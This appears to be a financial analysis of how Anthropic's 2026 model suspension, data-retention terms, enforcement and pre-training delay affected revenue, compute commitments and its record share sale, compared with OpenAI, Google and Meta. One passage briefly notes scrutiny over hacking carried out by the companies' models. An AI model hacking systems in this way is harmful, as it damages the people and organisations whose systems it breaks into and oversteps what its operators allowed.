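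The ceiling leaves out customers who left during the suspension and never came back. Some evidence suggests that few large customers left. Each of Anthropic's five biggest customers spent a record amount in the third quarter, The Indian Express reported. All other customers together provided 79% of revenue, up from 64% in the first quarter, so they were spending much more too. Some companies may still have moved part of their work to a rival, and growth elsewhere would hide that.

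### Data retention and Fable's customers

Anthropic also imposed a less dramatic restriction that lasted much longer. From release, it stored everything customers sent to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days to look for misuse, and said it wouldn't train on the data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* (2026). A hospital or law firm that has promised its clients that no supplier will keep their data might have to use another model.

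Anthropic's data retention terms for Mythos and Fable were unpopular with business customers, and the company named them as a risk in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). In August, OpenAI offered to keep no data at all. On 2 September, Anthropic announced a system that runs automated checks in the customer's own cloud, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. On 23 November, Anthropic said business customers could store the records themselves.

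A rule that drives away a modest share of customers for months can cost as much as a widely reported suspension. Customers could buy Fable 5 or its successor on about 149 of the 167 days between Fable 5's release and the November change, with the suspension accounting for the rest. If the terms lost Anthropic 12% of the sales it would otherwise have made with these models, they cost as much as taking the model off the market for 18 days. If the September system solved the problem as soon as Anthropic announced it, the terms would have had to lose about 27% of sales to cost as much.

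thezvi lists the retention terms among his reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, though he doesn't estimate their cost. The terms were a choice about how to watch for misuse, and Anthropic later found a way to do that without storing the data itself. At least part of the loss was therefore avoidable, and Anthropic might have prevented it by building the later system before the launch.

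### Money from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. It received this money "before restricting or terminating their access", according to its prospectus as quoted in *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026). On revenue of $33.24 billion, that is $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion.

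The 5% to 7% of revenue that Anthropic earned from customers it flagged is roughly what it puts at risk by enforcing its rules more strictly, not money it has already lost. If it had cut off all these customers at the start of the third quarter, and they accounted for the same share of sales then, its revenue would have grown by 36% to 39% instead of 47%. Anthropic expects the share to fall as enforcement improves but says it doesn't know how much revenue that will cost or when, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

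Anthropic may have earned up to $2.3 billion from violations of its Claude access rules, including reselling access without permission, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press. Enforcing the rules would probably cost Anthropic less than that, because it could use the chips to serve other customers. Some people who bought from an unauthorised reseller could also sign up with Anthropic directly, though not those in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as Russia. Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and many Russian users lost their accounts in October.

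Some of this enforcement also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. A ban on resale, for example, protects its prices. Blocking rivals that train their own models on Claude's answers gives up sales now but may keep Claude ahead for longer, which could bring in enough revenue later to make up for the loss. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from this kind of training, according to Asianet Newsable.

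### Revenue during the pauses

The table compares Anthropic's quarterly revenue in 2026 with the limits on its best models. The growth rates are from CNBC, as given in Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish report on the amended prospectus.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Access to Anthropic's best models |
|---|---|---|---|
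| January–March | $4.73 billion | 132% | Mythos Preview in internal use only, from 24 February |
| April–June | $11.56 billion | 144% | Mythos Preview restricted; Fable 5 on general sale for three days |
| July–September | $16.96 billion | 47% | Fable 5, then 5.1, on general sale, with data retention |

Sales were strong in the second quarter and weak in the third, the opposite of what you would expect if restrictions were the main influence. This suggests that other things mattered more, though it doesn't mean that restrictions help sales.

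Several explanations for the slowdown have little to do with safety. EconoTimes reported that new prices and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. thezvi also points to disappointing Opus models, strong competition from Astra, and a possible summer dip.

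Some customers had also begun to worry about their bills. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, that spending equaled nearly four days of Anthropic's revenue at the May run rate. Companies that found they had overspent would cut back later. Growth of 144% a quarter would also multiply revenue by about 35 in a year, which no company of this size could keep up for long.

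The suspension itself can't explain the slowdown unless it drove customers away permanently. All 18 days fell in the second quarter, so any lost sales lowered that quarter's revenue and raised the third quarter's growth rate. If Anthropic lost $500 million in sales in June, third-quarter growth would have been only 41% without that loss.

OpenAI's sales seem to have risen quickly during its own pauses. Press reports put its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion in late September, though Axios got the later figure from unnamed sources. The true increase may have been smaller, because one report gave "revenue run rate" and the other "annual recurring revenue", which companies don't always calculate in the same way.

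A rough estimate from those reports is that Astra's delay cost OpenAI about $2.2 billion, or 27 days of sales at $30 billion a year. This assumes that OpenAI could have released Astra on 7 August instead of 3 September, that Astra caused the entire $30 billion increase, and that a rival will end Astra's sales window on a fixed date. The real loss could be much smaller, because Astra was probably not the only reason for the increase and might not have been ready on 7 August. It could also be larger if Astra's sales kept growing after September, because the delay removes days from the end of the window, when sales would be higher.

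A pause in training reduces sales only later, when the delayed model would have been on the market, so OpenAI's rising run rate in September is no evidence that its training pauses won't reduce revenue. Anthropic's delay to pre-training may not affect its sales until well into 2027.

Fourth-quarter results might help in estimating the lost revenue, but the quarter doesn't end until 31 December. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, its latest published results were for the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Even if Claude Opus 5.5 leads to a strong fourth quarter, as thezvi expects, the total will combine the effects of a better model, stricter enforcement and looser retention terms without showing how much each contributed.

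### Sales by model, before and after a restriction

Anthropic could learn much more about the lost revenue from its daily sales of each model. It evidently keeps some such records, since it has reported how much revenue came from models less than six months old. The Fable 5 suspension would be especially useful to study because the model went off sale suddenly and came back on a known date, while most other models stayed available.

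If customers replaced Fable 5 with Anthropic's other models, sales of Opus 4.8 should have risen in mid-June by about as much as sales of Fable 5 fell. If they postponed their work, total spending should have dropped in June and then risen above its earlier trend for a while in July. A drop with no later catch-up would mean Anthropic had lost the sales. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so Anthropic would also need to compare customers who had started using it heavily with similar ones who hadn't.

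The same approach would work for the retention terms. Anthropic could check whether customers with strict data rules increased their spending on Fable after 23 November more than customers who had never minded the terms. For Astra, OpenAI could check whether customers whose requests the model refused later moved their other work elsewhere. It would need to compare them with customers in the same business who had no requests refused, since security firms may be changing suppliers for other reasons.

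Quarterly revenue totals are too coarse to measure the losses from delaying or restricting a model. A $300 million loss from the suspension would have been less than 3% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, in a quarter when revenue more than doubled.

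## Whether lower revenue leads to smaller training runs

Lost sales slow the next model only if they lead the developer to buy less compute or start training later. Some people expect them to do so because sales pay for much of a developer's compute. Others expect investors to make up any shortfall. A third possibility is that neither sales nor new investment matters much to the next run, because the developer signed its chip contracts a year or more earlier.

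Anthropic's accounts best fit the third possibility for the next year or so. The company has enough cash to lose a quarter of sales without having to shrink its next training run. But it has also promised to pay several times what it holds, mostly in later years, and can do so only if sales keep growing or investors provide much more money.

### Who has paid for Anthropic's compute

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion covered 96% of its operating costs, leaving an operating loss of $0.69 billion. Those costs included $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure.

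Investors paid for a larger share of Anthropic's spending in earlier years. Anthropic took in $5.0 billion from 2023 to 2025, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, which brings its total revenue through June 2026 to about $21.3 billion. By then it had also raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent about $31 billion. Customers provided roughly 69% of that and investors 31%.

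These averages don't show what happens when sales fall short, because a company with savings can keep paying for compute after losing revenue. Even with no sales, Anthropic's reserve in June would have paid for nearly seven and a half years of compute at the first-half rate, though it would run out sooner in practice because the compute bill is growing fast. No delay so far has come close to stopping all of the company's sales. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 probably cost $230 million to $320 million, or about 0.2% of the reserve. Anthropic earned more than three times as much in interest on its cash during the same half-year, over $1 billion according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

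Anthropic's third quarter is a rough test of whether compute spending follows sales. Revenue growth slowed sharply, but the company still bought $5 billion of short-term compute. That purchase turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic could afford the purchase, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, slightly more than in June, The Tech Portal reported.

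This is decent evidence that a slow quarter doesn't force Anthropic to cut back. But the company may have ordered the compute before it noticed the slowdown, and it may have needed much of it to serve customers rather than train models.

### An $80.7 billion loss that used little cash

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mostly on convertible notes.

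Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million through a note that will turn into 1% of its shares. If the company is later worth $50 billion, the note is worth $500 million. Under the accounting rules Anthropic follows, the company records the extra $400 million as a loss, because it now owes the investor something more valuable. The company pays no cash, but its other shareholders bear the loss because they will own a smaller part of the company once the note becomes shares.

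The charge grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more, and that higher valuation made it easier to raise money for compute. thezvi recommends treating the notes as already converted, and points out that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $417 billion to more than $1 trillion, mainly because people count different things.

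The lowest figure covers only what Anthropic must pay however its business performs. Using a confidential draft of the prospectus, Reuters calculated at least $518 billion of planned spending over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic couldn't cancel or had to pay regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. That 80% comes to about $414 billion, which is close to the lowest figure.

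The New York Times reached $807 billion by adding up the maximum cost of each contract in the October filing, including contracts that Anthropic can cancel. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company reported a week later that it had obligations of $895.4 billion as of 30 September and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts.

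| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $417 billion | Payments Anthropic can't avoid |
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years |
| At least $518 billion | Planned infrastructure spending over ten years, in an earlier draft |
| About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers |
| Up to $807 billion | The most that the contracts in the October filing could cost |
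| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of contractual obligations |
| $1,045–1,070 billion | The same total plus arrangements without fixed amounts |

Only $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic's September reserve would cover that nearly twice, even without any sales. Some of the payments run until 2045.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the largest orders. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on partner fees and marketing. If that continues, it will need about $127 billion a year in sales to pay for those five deals alone, nearly twice its annual pace in the third quarter. Staff and other contracts raise the requirement further, and Understanding AI puts the total at hundreds of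 billions of dollars a year.

If repeated delays kept Anthropic's sales 10% below $127 billion a year, it would have about $10 billion less for compute each year, or $51 billion less over five years. That is a large sum, but less than half of its September reserve.

### What happens first when sales fall short

If a developer has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, a late release reduces its profit before it reduces its compute. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $10 billion for a quarter's compute, has $1 billion in other costs and expects $12 billion in sales, for a profit of $1 billion. If a delay costs it a tenth of its sales, it loses $200 million, but it still has the same number of chips and can start its next training run on time.

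A developer that wants to limit such losses can cut only the spending it hasn't yet committed. Anthropic could buy less short-term compute or cancel its SpaceX lease, which Muppidi and Hirsch say it can do from 2027 with 90 days' notice. It could also order less capacity for later years. It buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so sales lost in early 2027 would mostly affect training runs in 2028.

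A developer that loses revenue could also use some of its research chips to serve customers. Anthropic has more demand than its chips can serve, and in the first half of 2026 it earned about $6.80 for each dollar of compute it used for paying customers. At that rate, it could replace $1 billion of lost revenue by moving about $146 million of compute to customers, which is 2.5% of what it spent on training, research and internal use in those six months. This assumes that the extra customers would pay as much as existing ones. They might pay less, so the true share might be a few times larger. Even so, a developer that is short of chips can make up a moderate loss of revenue without much harm to research.

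A company that can't find enough new customers has no such option, because its spare chips earn nothing and it still has to pay for them. Kahn expects Anthropic's commitments to put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slows. Kahawatungu reported that Anthropic told investors it might need to raise more money "sooner than expected". Anthropic also defended investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*).

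### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI relies more on new investment. According to press reports, its spending is projected to exceed its income by a total of close to $280 billion by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $56 billion a year. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising $30 billion would cover six or seven months of the projected shortfall.

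If OpenAI's sales were running at nearly $70 billion a year, as reported that month, they would cover a little over half of its spending, and investors would cover the rest. This estimate is very rough because it compares one month's sales with a five-year average of spending. But it suggests that OpenAI has to keep persuading investors to fund it, while Anthropic has already raised enough for its near-term needs.

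OpenAI also decided against selling shares to the public in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought a sale would be ill-advised then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday*, and he reportedly gave safety as a reason. Waiting may also have helped OpenAI financially. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook had said in June that OpenAI could watch how investors reacted to Anthropic's accounts before setting its own price, according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*.

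Google and Meta depend least on sales of AI models, because advertising can pay for their research. Advertisers kept paying Meta when it delayed Muse. Understanding AI reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, was one of only two companies outside banking with larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June. The share of these companies' AI funding that effectively depends on model sales is close to zero as long as the parent company is willing to keep paying. That willingness could change if its AI models do badly for several years.

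A limit that cost every developer the same amount in sales would therefore hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google or Meta. Anthropic has also agreed to pay Google $111 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal as quoted by thezvi. Google would still receive that money if Anthropic's sales fell, and could spend some of it on its own models.

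### When investors expect trouble

Safety problems can also shrink a developer's budget before it loses any sales. If investors think a government will order models off the market, or that an accident will lead to lawsuits, they will pay less for the developer's shares and charge more for loans.

This effect could be much larger than the sales lost to any one delay. In early October, investors had talked of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion, but in November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At a $2 trillion valuation, the price would have been about $111, and the same shares would have raised about $26 billion more, roughly 80 times the $320 million in sales that the Fable 5 suspension may have cost.

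But there is little evidence that safety concerns caused the fall in value. It followed the release of Anthropic's financial details, during a worldwide fall in AI shares. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier come under scrutiny over hacking by their models, but The Straits Times reported that this didn't seem to discourage prospective investors. Anthropic had also delayed its listing, which it had been expected to file for soon after the summer, but the newspaper gave no reason. If safety concerns explained only a tenth of the fall, they would still have cost the company about $2.6 billion in new money.

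Borrowing is less sensitive to safety scares. Anthropic's junior debt, which it would repay after its other loans if it ran into trouble, seems to yield around 8.5%, according to thezvi. If a safety scare raised the rate on $10 billion of new debt by one percentage point, the company would pay an extra $100 million a year, a small amount compared with its compute bill.

Money that one developer can't raise may go to another. Analysts quoted by Saini and Wang thought OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to go public before Wall Street's money ran out. If so, OpenAI may have left more for Anthropic by postponing its listing, and training spending across the industry would have fallen by less than OpenAI's did.

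### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic had little trouble raising money. On 10 November, it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, it set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares to about 980 million, including some sold by existing shareholders. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

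Six companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of the developer's shares privately. Several of them also supply the developer with compute, so they have a reason to help it through a bad quarter, though a long slump would hurt them too.

The sale's underwriters later bought extra shares, bringing the public offering to 1.127 billion shares. The new money and its September cash gave Anthropic about $249 billion before fees. If it then lost a full quarter of revenue at the third-quarter level, it could still pay the commitments due within 12 months more than three times over.

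Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. According to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), they opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows.

That day, Dario Amodei said the money strengthened the company's resolve to take as long as it needed to make its models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders have limited power to make him hurry, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which would reduce the amount the company raises in its next share sale.

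On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is probably the delay of more than a month that the company had already disclosed. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

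The next run was therefore late for reasons unrelated to money, at a company that had just raised more than $100 billion. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. With this much cash, it can do so without shrinking its next training run.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated report. The report also mentions an analyst's higher estimate of Anthropic's sales and the company's addition to a major share index. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* links later gains to research on weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic published the same day as the delay. Investors may have disliked the delay but bought the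 shares for these other reasons. They may also have already known about the delay from the prospectus.

By 4 December the shares had reached $126, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. At that price, Anthropic could raise $10 billion by selling 79 million shares, compared with 120 million at $83. The company evidently still had enough willing investors after the six-week delay, at least at first. Investors might react differently to a delay that followed an accident, or one that a government imposed with no end date.

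### The loop with Anthropic's figures

The calculation of how lost sales delay later models can now use figures closer to Anthropic's. It still assumes a six-month sales window, compute that grows fivefold each year, and a month of testing for every model.

In the short run, cash replaces any lost sales, so the effective revenue share of funding is about zero. In the long run, if Anthropic used all of its roughly $249 billion in cash to meet its commitments and investors provided nothing more, sales would have to pay for about 40% of the $417 billion in commitments it can't avoid, or 72% of the full $895.4 billion. Both shares include compute for customers as well as for training, because Anthropic doesn't publish separate commitments for each. The shares would be higher if the company spent some of its cash on staff or other costs.

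The table uses the more exact formula for the time a developer needs to make up a shortfall. The last column assumes that customers keep using the developer's old model during the delay, and that the old model earns two-thirds of what the new one would have earned.

| Case | Revenue share | Eventual lag if the developer loses all sales during the delay | Eventual lag if it keeps two-thirds of them |
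|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, cash replaces lost sales | 0% | 1.0 month | 1.0 month |
| Long run, unavoidable payments only | 40% | 2.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Long run, all $895.4 billion | 72% | Over 6 months by the fifth model | 1.4 months |

The last column is more realistic for Anthropic, because it has always had other models to sell. In that case, testing every model for a month would eventually delay each one by about six to twelve days on top of the delay from the testing itself. If investors provided another $200 billion, the 72% share would fall to about 50% and the lag to 1.3 months.

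However, the formula is probably wrong about the timing. In it, the developer cuts its compute a little after each late release, but long contracts would maintain its supply of chips through several quarters of weak sales. If sales stayed weak and investors refused to provide more money, Anthropic might eventually have to renegotiate its contracts or default on them. It could then lose much of its compute at once, so a series of delays might have almost no effect on training for years and then a severe one.
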